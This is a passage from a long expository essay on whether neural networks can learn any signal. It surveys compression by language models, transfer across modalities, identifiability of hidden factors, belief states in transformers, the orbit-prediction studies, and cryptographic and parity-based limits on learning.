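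Better networks for DNA or brain signals may still be possible. But listing fields in which networks do fairly well isn't enough to show that one architecture can learn any kind of signal, because simple methods do fairly well in those fields too.

### One network for several kinds of signal

The evidence that one trained network can handle several kinds of signal is more consistent. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues also trained transformers on mixtures of data, including one with 55 gigabytes each of text, images and audio. The network trained on this mixture compressed each kind almost as well as a specialised network trained on three times as much data of that kind. Long and colleagues trained a single network on all their audio collections. It did slightly worse than separate networks on most of them, but better on piano recordings from YouTube and on spoken digits.

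These networks had been trained on every kind of signal in the test. GPT-6 is harder to classify. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that these general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. The laboratory results involved some specialised help. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes those results in more detail.

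In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 per cent. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

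In a computer-based test that involved designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7 per cent of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that OpenAI itself says the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence and that memorised answers may have raised some of the benchmark scores.

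The results show that a general-purpose model can compete with specialised ones on part of a difficult scientific task, but not that a network learns about proteins by learning to predict ordinary prose. Biologists have written a great deal about protein structure, and the summary describes the models as using knowledge of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A model with that knowledge can write a program to work out a protein's shape, which is a different skill from finding the pattern in an unfamiliar signal.

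### From language to other signals

A proper test of transfer gives a network a kind of signal that was absent from its training. Lu and colleagues came close to this in an early experiment, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021). They took a GPT-2 already trained on text, kept most of its weights fixed, and trained only the input and output layers, the codes for each symbol's position and the settings that rescale values between layers. The adapted network did about as well on numerical calculations, image classification and protein folds as transformers or LSTMs trained from scratch. They suggested that the attention layers had learned from language how to process sequences of any kind.

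The match with networks trained from scratch does not settle how much language contributed, because fixed layers can be useful even with random weights. Jeon and colleagues cite a clearer test from 2024, in which researchers removed the pretrained language models from forecasting systems built around them and the forecasts got no worse. They also cite work in which simple linear models rivalled transformers at forecasting.

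In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), Mirchandani and colleagues tested whether language models could complete patterns written in unfamiliar symbols. They used ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids; the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers wrote the grids as text, then replaced the symbols for the colours with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The models still solved some of the puzzles, so something they had learned about patterns did not depend on familiar symbols. The researchers hypothesised that it could help with new kinds of signal.

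In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested two families of large language models, Llama 2 and Chinchilla, on images and sound. The models had been trained mostly on text. The researchers cut a gigabyte of greyscale photographs into patches of 32 by 64 pixels and a gigabyte of recorded speech into short pieces, each 2,048 bytes long like the patches. The model predicted each piece from start to finish, and the researchers converted its log loss into a compressed size. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could adapt only by in-context learning.

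The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model. The standard programs could use the whole file instead of separate pieces.

| Compressor | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia | Random bytes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gzip | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 100.0 |
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 107.8 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million weights) | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.0 | 224.0 |
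| Chinchilla (1 billion) | 62.2 | 24.9 | 11.3 | 108.8 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 53.4 | 23.1 | 8.9 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 48.0 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 100.8 |

The largest model compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4 per cent for photographs and 16.4 per cent for speech, which do not match this table. Accidental contamination of the training data is unlikely to explain the model's performance, though some websites may have contained images or sounds encoded as text. When the model compressed random bytes, the resulting file was less than 1 per cent larger than the original, so the model rarely predicted patterns that were not there.

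The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the photographs when used to compress them. A predictor that treated all 256 byte values as equally likely would have left the size unchanged. The transformer did much worse because it kept giving high probabilities to bytes that would be likely in an encyclopaedia.

### The size of the model

The largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the receiver has no copy of the model, its size must count towards the compressed size, and one gigabyte of photographs becomes about 140 gigabytes, or 14,048 per cent of the original. PNG compresses the photographs to 58.5 per cent of their original size, and counting the PNG program adds almost nothing because it is small.

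Sending the model adds the same number of bytes however much data it compresses. Chinchilla saves 0.105 gigabytes more than PNG on each gigabyte of photographs, so its total size, including the model, would match PNG's after about 1,300 gigabytes. For speech, it would match FLAC's after about 1,400 gigabytes.

The figures without the weights are a fair measure of how well a text-trained model predicts images. Engineers had fixed the weights before the test, mostly by training on text, so they could hardly contain a copy of the photographs. But the weights must be counted to judge whether the model is close to the shortest description of the data, and they amount to about 1.1 trillion bits, while the entire file of photographs has only 8 billion. Solomonoff's predictor has a regret bound based on the length of a rival's code, so with Chinchilla as the rival, the bound would be too large to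 be useful on so little data.

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues avoided the problem by using networks small enough to compete even when their weights were counted in the compressed size. The largest had about 20 million weights and took up 40 megabytes, which adds 4 percentage points to the compression ratio for a gigabyte of data. The networks did well on the kinds of data they had trained on but failed to beat the standard programs on any other kind.

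Training on a second kind of data did not help either. A network trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed new text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and another 82.5 of images or audio. The small network presumably used part of its capacity on the other data and learned nothing from it that helped with text. The researchers conclude that they "do not observe the emergence of universal compression".

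Large models may transfer better because of their size, because their training text is more varied, or both. Chinchilla's training text included computer code and many kinds of website, while the small transformer in the same study was trained only on Wikipedia. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Cowsik and colleagues' small networks transferred to photographs and speech after training on the outputs of programs. Those outputs covered a wide range of patterns, so variety probably matters too.

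The result for sound is also fragile. When Long and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2 on more kinds of recording, FLAC compressed better in almost every case. On 16-bit speech from the collection Delétang and colleagues used, FLAC made the files 1.74 times smaller and Llama 2 made them 1.64 times smaller. On 24-bit music the factors were 1.63 and 1.07. Even at 8 bits, the smaller of their two Llama models beat FLAC only on spoken digits and sound effects.

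This last finding conflicts with the earlier figures for speech. At 8 bits, the later experiment used pieces half as long, which gave the model less material to adapt to and may explain part of the difference. On present evidence, large language models have learned patterns that help with some images and sounds, but whether they outperform a specialised program depends on details such as the recording format.

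### Knowledge that people supply

Before a network can learn from a signal, people have to decide how to prepare the data and design the network. These decisions are part of the learner's inductive bias, although reports of a network's success often mention them only briefly.

The tokeniser is one such decision. In experiments by Delétang and colleagues, the best tokeniser for text depended on the size of the network. A network of 38 million weights compressed Wikipedia to 6.4 per cent of its size when it read single characters, and to 9.0 per cent when it read longer units from a list of 20,000. A network of 200,000 weights did better with the longer units, reaching 19.3 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent for single characters.

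For sound, the choice of how to divide the data into symbols can determine whether training is possible. A 24-bit measurement has 16.7 million possible values, and Long and colleagues estimate that a network with a separate output for each would need about 12 billion weights in its last layer alone. They split each measurement into three bytes, from most to least significant, so the network chooses among only 256 values at a time. This works because people know that the measurements are numbers whose leading digits matter most.

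Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used no tokeniser, but they still had to choose the order of the pixels and how many bytes the network could use at once (its window). The best window was at most 2,048 bytes for text and 8,192 for images. The larger window covers only about 1 per cent of a 512-by-512-pixel colour picture. One architecture succeeded on every kind of data in the study, but only after the researchers had tried different settings for each.

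Knowledge also enters through the training examples. OpenAI trained GPT-4b micro on protein sequences together with information about their evolution and function, which biologists had already worked out. Engineers also add altered copies of the examples, a technique called augmentation. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so training on both versions teaches the network that left and right seldom matter, although mirroring would be harmful with written words.

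DNA has a symmetry of its own, because each molecule has two strands and the sequence of one determines the sequence of the other. Civale and colleagues changed their counting method to treat a string of bases and its counterpart on the opposite strand as the same. On tasks where the strand should make no difference, this improved 20 of 26 results, with a typical gain of 0.018 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The typical gain was zero on tasks where the strand does matter.

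The contribution of such knowledge therefore ranges from slight to decisive, and nobody has a single figure for it. Jeon and colleagues provide one direct comparison from the development of their own EEG model. On a task with imagined movements, replacing a general-purpose first layer with a set of frequency filters raised the score from 0.538 to 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. Pretraining the finished model raised its accuracy on the same recordings by at most 0.024.

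The researchers had also meant the filters to cover frequencies from 2 to 100 hertz, but an error in a formula made all 64 of them block almost everything above 1 hertz. Brain rhythms between 8 and 30 hertz, which change when a person imagines moving, made up 14 per cent of the signal's power before filtering and 0.58 per cent after. Training could have changed the filters' cut-off frequencies, but 25,000 steps did not correct the error.

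## Predicting a signal and recovering its hidden structure

A network that compresses photographs or speech well may not have learned what produced them. The data can guarantee the sixth premise, that good prediction captures the hidden structure, only if the structure is identifiable. A structure is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, up to changes that do not matter, such as swapping the names of the two hidden coins.

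*On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) defines a concept as identifiable within a class if no other concept in the class has the same set of possible observations. Whether a concept is identifiable therefore depends on which other concepts the class contains. In the coin example, the class could include a machine that stores only the number *b*, prints a 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8*b*, and then updates *b* by Bayes' rule. The machine produces every sequence with the same probability as the person with the coins, but it contains no coins and never switches anything. Someone who assumes there are two coins can estimate their biases from a long record of tosses, but the record gives no evidence that coins, rather than the machine, produced it.

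### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose a program draws discs. The size depends on a number z₁ and the brightness on a number z₂, and both are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

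A rotation does not change distances, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second program could sample u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and draw the same discs with the same probabilities, so nobody can tell from the pictures which program drew them. But in the second program, raising u₁ alone makes the disc larger and dimmer, and raising u₂ alone makes it larger and brighter.

More pictures would not help us choose between the two programs, because Bayes' rule multiplies the credibility of both by the same factor each time and the ratio never changes. Solomonoff's mixture would keep both forever. If the rotation made the second program 20 bits longer, the first would remain about a million times as credible, but only because of the choice of universal machine. The regret bound does not distinguish them either, because it concerns predictions and both programs make the same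 ones.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem also arises with non-Gaussian variables. For two or more independent latent variables with any probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions produce new variables that have exactly the same distribution, although each new variable depends on all the old ones.

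The proof replaces each variable by its percentile, replaces the percentile by the matching point on a Gaussian bell curve, rotates the resulting values, and then reverses the first two steps. Suppose two variables are uniform between 0 and 1, and the first rises from 0.5 to 0.84 while the second stays at 0.5. The Gaussian values go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.76), so changing one original variable has changed both new ones.

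Researchers call a representation disentangled if each hidden factor controls its own part of it. The theorem shows that a method that learns only from unlabelled observations cannot guarantee a disentangled representation, because a representation that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for another that produces the same data. Learning a disentangled representation therefore requires an inductive bias that suits the data.

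Locatello and colleagues then tested six popular methods on seven collections of simple images with known factors. In each method, one network reduces an image to ten numbers and another rebuilds the image from them, while a penalty favours numbers that separate the factors. They trained each method on each collection with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other random choices, for a total of 12,600 models. The method explained an average of 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the seed.

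A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the lucky runs without labels. Settings chosen on one collection did at least as well as a random choice 59 per cent of the time on another collection, and 55 per cent of the time if the measure of success changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. The images were toy-like and later methods may do better, but the theorem applies to any method that makes no further assumptions.

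### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that this is possible for non-Gaussian sources if the mixing is linear, meaning that each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. The original order and scale of the sources can't be recovered. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence is not enough in general to recover the sources if the mixing is nonlinear.

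Time can supply the missing information. Suppose z₁ changes slowly and z₂ changes quickly, with correlations between consecutive values of 0.9 and 0.1. At any one moment, the rotated pair still looks independent. But u₁ now and u₂ one step later have a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, so a learner that requires the sources to be independent over time can reject the rotated pair. If both sources changed at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and the learner could not reject the pair this way.

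An auxiliary label, such as the recording session, can serve the same purpose. If z₁ has a variance of 1 in the first session and 4 in the second, while z₂ has a variance of 1 in both, then u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.6 in the second session.

Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka extended the idea to nonlinear mixing in 2016. Their method cuts a signal into time segments and trains a network to recognise which segment an observation came from, so the network has to learn the features whose distribution changes between segments. A 2018 generalisation works with other kinds of label. It requires the mixing to be reversible, the factors to be independent of each other once the label is known, and the label to affect their distributions in sufficiently varied ways. With unlimited data and successful training, the method then recovers the factors, though possibly in a different order and with each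 transformed by its own one-to-one function. For example, it might recover the disc's size as a diameter or an area, but it would not mix size with brightness.

Interventions also help, because changing only the size of a disc changes one number in the original description and two in the rotated one. Achille and Soatto argue that a learner needs control over how it collects data in order to understand physical objects, especially by sight. They point out that a fixed set of photographs labelled "kitchen" could equally define "indoors" or "furniture". A learner that can take more pictures could test this by photographing an outdoor kitchen.

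Ordinary training data contains some of this extra information. Text and sound come in order, and web pages often pair pictures with captions. But nobody has shown that the hidden factors behind human language meet the conditions of these theorems.

### Beliefs inside a transformer

The theorems establish what a learner could recover, but they don't show what trained networks contain. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside networks trained on processes with known hidden states. An ideal observer of the two coins has to track *b*, which can be drawn as a point on a line segment, where each end represents certainty about one of the coins. With three hidden states, the observer's belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle that moves with each new symbol.

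The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. An ideal observer's belief consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. For each possible input, the researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer and used linear regression to estimate the three probabilities as weighted sums of these numbers. The estimates closely reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method cannot produce the fractal from unrelated numbers.

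This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network must output the probability of the next symbol, and that probability may reveal the belief. It does for the two coins, so any good predictor contains *b* in some form. The same is true of Mess3.

A second process, which gave a better test, prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. An observer who joins midway has to work out where in the cycle the sequence is. The observer can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs from all the network's layers together, but not from the final layer alone. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. The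 network therefore keeps information about later symbols that makes no difference to its prediction of the next one.

A network can track these beliefs without having identified the process. Tracking *b* is equally consistent with the person tossing coins and with the machine that only updates a number. Researchers must also know the right beliefs before they can run the regression, so nobody can yet use it to discover the hidden states of an unfamiliar signal.

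Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention handles all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. These corrections shrink exponentially the further back the symbol is.

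For the two coins, the formula starts at 0.5. A 1 on the latest toss adds 0.32, a 1 on the toss before adds 0.256, and each further step back multiplies the correction by 0.8. After a single 1 the total is 0.82, which is exactly right. After two 1s it is 1.076, which is too large to be a probability. The correct value, given by Bayes' rule, is 0.881. In the transformers, the points formed a different fractal after attention, and the next stage of calculation reshaped it into approximately the right one.

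In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs into one of 432 symbols at each step. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10, two per process. In the trained transformer, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation, compared with the 135 expected if it had tracked the combinations. Larger networks with ample room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When the processes were not quite independent, the transformers still tracked them separately at first, even though this made their predictions worse, and added dimensions later.

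Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone cannot guarantee this kind of separation. The two results are compatible because these processes unfold over time and transformers evidently have a bias towards separate parts.

The match with ideal beliefs has limits. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps each, and the error in the recovered beliefs fell smoothly along with the prediction loss. In one run of 100 million steps, however, the error later rose and began to level off. Since a finite transformer cannot represent these beliefs exactly, he suggests that it comes closer to them during training before settling on an approximation. He also notes that the error and the loss are only correlated, so more accurate beliefs may not cause the better predictions.

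### A transformer that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also acquires Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

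They then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small amount of new data, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For the real solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. Newton's law is

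F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was close to Newton's. When a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the program found the right law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb specific to each task. They found something similar with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. But predicting legal moves does not require knowing the full board, and when the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct it, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

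The formula search is less conclusive than it seems. Heavy and light planets follow almost the same path around a star, so no learner could work out the strength of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the method that found Newton's law received the masses directly. The network still did badly in their test on the real solar system, which avoids the problem by rescaling the forces so that each planet's mass cancels out.

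The Othello results are also mixed. In the main test, the researchers gave each board a random label, fine-tuned a transformer on 100 examples, and checked whether it made the same prediction for different move sequences leading to the same board. The pretrained transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708, so pretraining had not helped. But when the task was to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, pretraining raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. The network must have learned a good deal about the board, even if it did not treat different move sequences leading to the same board as equivalent.

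In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the orbit network failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues prepared the data. They had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers, random at first. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. In its internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters, so the network lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

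Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as continuous numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training corrected this, and the predictions were then more accurate than those of the best network that used bins.

Still, whether the network encoded Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force more accurately depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, linear regression could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, it could recover the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The version with 100 positions made better predictions, so choosing by loss alone would have selected Kepler's model.

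The restriction to two positions also gives away much of the answer. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt².

A network that receives only two positions almost has to calculate the acceleration. Every simulated orbit had the same central mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. Because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, nobody knows whether their network would use the force in a new task.

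Their experiment weakens the original negative result, because a transformer can contain either model. It is also a physical version of the rotation problem. An ellipse and a law of force make the same predictions on these orbits, and their predictions would differ only in a situation missing from the training data, such as a second star passing close by.

### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and sentences, converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they grow and learn more tasks. The most likely reason for such convergence would be that the data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the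 shadows, and the world that produces them corresponds to the real things.

To compare a vision network with a language network, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the *k* other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language network. The score is the fraction of items that the two lists share, averaged over all the pairs. If *k* is 10 and the lists share two items on average, the score is 0.2. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on 1,000 pairs with the same *k*.

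Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision networks more closely, even though the vision networks had trained only on images. More detailed captions made the match closer still. In another test, colours arranged by how often they occur together in photographs formed a layout similar to both the one that language models learn from text and the one that people perceive.

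The trend is clear, but the highest score in the main comparison between vision and language was only 0.16, which means the networks shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the networks.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, also challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their challenge implies that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as networks grow. For example, if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, larger networks will tend to score higher simply because they have more layers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that similar structure is not enough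 to determine what a representation is about, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

Huh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for convergence. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from unrelated ones. With enough data, such a learner represents observations *a* and *b* by lists of numbers f(a) and f(b) for which

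f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + a constant.

The left side multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture and sentence belonged to only one event, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for sentences, so both learners would arrive at the same similarities.

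Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even in their ideal world, the learners would match only in the products f(a) · f(b), and rotating all the lists together leaves those products unchanged. A vision network and a language network could therefore give the same similarity for every pair of discs without either separating size from brightness.

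## Signals that are random or too costly to learn

A network can fail to predict a signal for three reasons. The signal may be noise, with no pattern to find. It may have a pattern that no feasible computation can detect. Or some efficient method may find the pattern while a network trained by gradient descent misses it.

### Noise and chaos

A short counting argument shows that almost all strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits. To shorten one of them by more than *k* bits, a compressor needs a description of at most n − k − 1 bits, and the number of such descriptions is

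1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

Each description can stand for only one string, so among binary strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2^k has a description more than *k* bits shorter than the string itself. If *k* is 20, that is fewer than one in a million, whatever the length. This holds for every compressor, including the ideal one that finds the shortest program.

However, nobody can prove that a particular long string is incompressible. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every consistent formal system of mathematics has a limit L, and that the system cannot prove that any specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026), L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So a learner that finds no pattern in a large file cannot rule one out.

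Many signals mix pattern with noise. Suppose a source produces each symbol x with probability P(x), and a predictor gives it probability Q(x). The predictor's average log loss is

Σ P(x) log₂ 1/P(x) + Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is the entropy of the source. The second is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, so even a perfect predictor has an expected loss equal to the entropy.

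In the example of the two hidden coins, an observer who was told after each toss which coin the person had just used could predict the next result correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For this observer, the entropy of the next toss is 0.68 bits. A network that receives only the results has less information, so its average loss will be at least 0.68 bits per toss, whatever its size and however long it trains.

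A source can also follow a simple, exact rule and still become unpredictable. One such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole part, and repeats. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left. Someone who has measured the starting number to 30 binary digits can predict the first digit after the point for 30 rounds, counting the start, but has no information about that digit in later rounds. A measurement twice as precise adds only one more round. Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. Learning the rule better does not help, because the missing information is in the starting point. Finzi and colleagues note that a learner can still learn how often a chaotic system visits each of its states in the long run.

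### Patterns that no feasible computation can find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. One generator in the machine-learning library Jax encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Cryptographers consider a generator secure if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish its output from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. In 1982 Andrew Yao restated this condition as the requirement that no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

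Suppose a generator's program takes 5,000 bits and its seed takes 256. Solomonoff's mixture contains the program with that seed, so its total loss on a million bits of output would be at most about 5,256 bits, and it would assign high probability to nearly all of them. But no computer can run the full mixture, and trying every seed could take up to 2^256 (about 10⁷⁷) attempts. An efficient learner loses about 1 bit on every symbol, as it would on coin tosses.

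Secure generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography depends on them.

The same assumption limits what a learner can do with labelled examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit can compute. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published this result in 1994, and Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) cite it in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*.

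For example, suppose each number is labelled with the first bit of its encryption under a secret key. A fairly small circuit or neural network that contains the key can compute these labels. But a learner that studied many labelled numbers and then predicted new labels better than chance would have broken the cipher. The network exists, as the representation theorems lead one to expect, but no feasible training method will find it.

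Abbe and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot always find the weights that fit best, since otherwise it could learn all these functions. Finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a network with only two hidden units, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The task remains NP-hard when another network of the same kind produced the labels.

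If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these results refute the claim that a network can feasibly learn any computable signal. They are weaker evidence against Hassabis's conjecture, because ciphers, unlike natural processes, are designed to hide their patterns.

### A pattern that is easy for linear algebra

Suppose someone picks 10 positions in a string of 50 bits. A string's label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner sees random strings with their labels and has to work out which of about 10¹⁰ possible sets of positions was picked. This is called learning a sparse parity.

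Linear algebra can find the right set without searching through them. Let sᵢ be 1 if position *i* is one of the ten and 0 if it is not. Each example then gives an equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₅₀x₅₀ = y (mod 2),

where xᵢ is the bit in position *i* and y is the label. In a version with three positions, suppose the string 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. The first example gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, and the third gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0, so s₃ must be 1. The second gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, so s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 1. The label therefore depends on the first and third positions. With 50 positions, 60 random examples are enough about 99.9 per cent of the time, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

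This method needs correct labels. If one label in 100 is wrong, more than half of all batches of 60 examples are still free of errors, so the learner can try several batches. With 5,000 positions, it would need a batch of about 5,000 correct examples, which would come up about once in 10²² attempts. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that even slight noise is believed to make sparse parities inherently computationally hard to learn, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this. A little noise may therefore prevent every efficient method from learning a pattern.

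Parities are also hard for any learner that improves its guess step by step. If it has nine of the ten positions right, its predictions are correct exactly half the time, because they are wrong whenever the bit it wrongly included differs from the one it missed. A guess with no correct positions does equally well, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether the learner is getting closer.

### Learning from averages

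Kearns introduced the statistical query model to describe learners that receive only averages, never individual examples. The learner chooses a function of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole source to within a tolerance τ.

For any one query, each possible parity would shift the average by some amount from its value under random labels, and the squares of these shifts add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, at most 10,000 sets of positions can therefore shift the average by more than the tolerance. If the true set is not among them, the learner may receive the same answer as for random labels, which eliminates at most those 10,000 sets. Finding the right set among 10¹⁰ may therefore take a million queries.

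The gradient of a network's average loss consists of averages like these, one for each weight. A single training step for a network with a million weights therefore makes a million queries, so the bound does not rule out the network finding 10 positions out of 50. With 20 positions out of 200, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets, and the same network might need more than 10¹⁷ steps. Finding the positions with linear algebra would take slightly more than 200 examples.

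*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a similar limit for gradient descent on the full average loss, with a little random noise added to each step. For large *n*, no network of polynomial size can learn parities of *n* bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. This holds even when the noise is exponentially small. A learner using linear algebra could remove the same amount of noise from the labels by rounding. Gradient descent fails because the contributions of different examples almost cancel out in the average, and the noise hides what is left.

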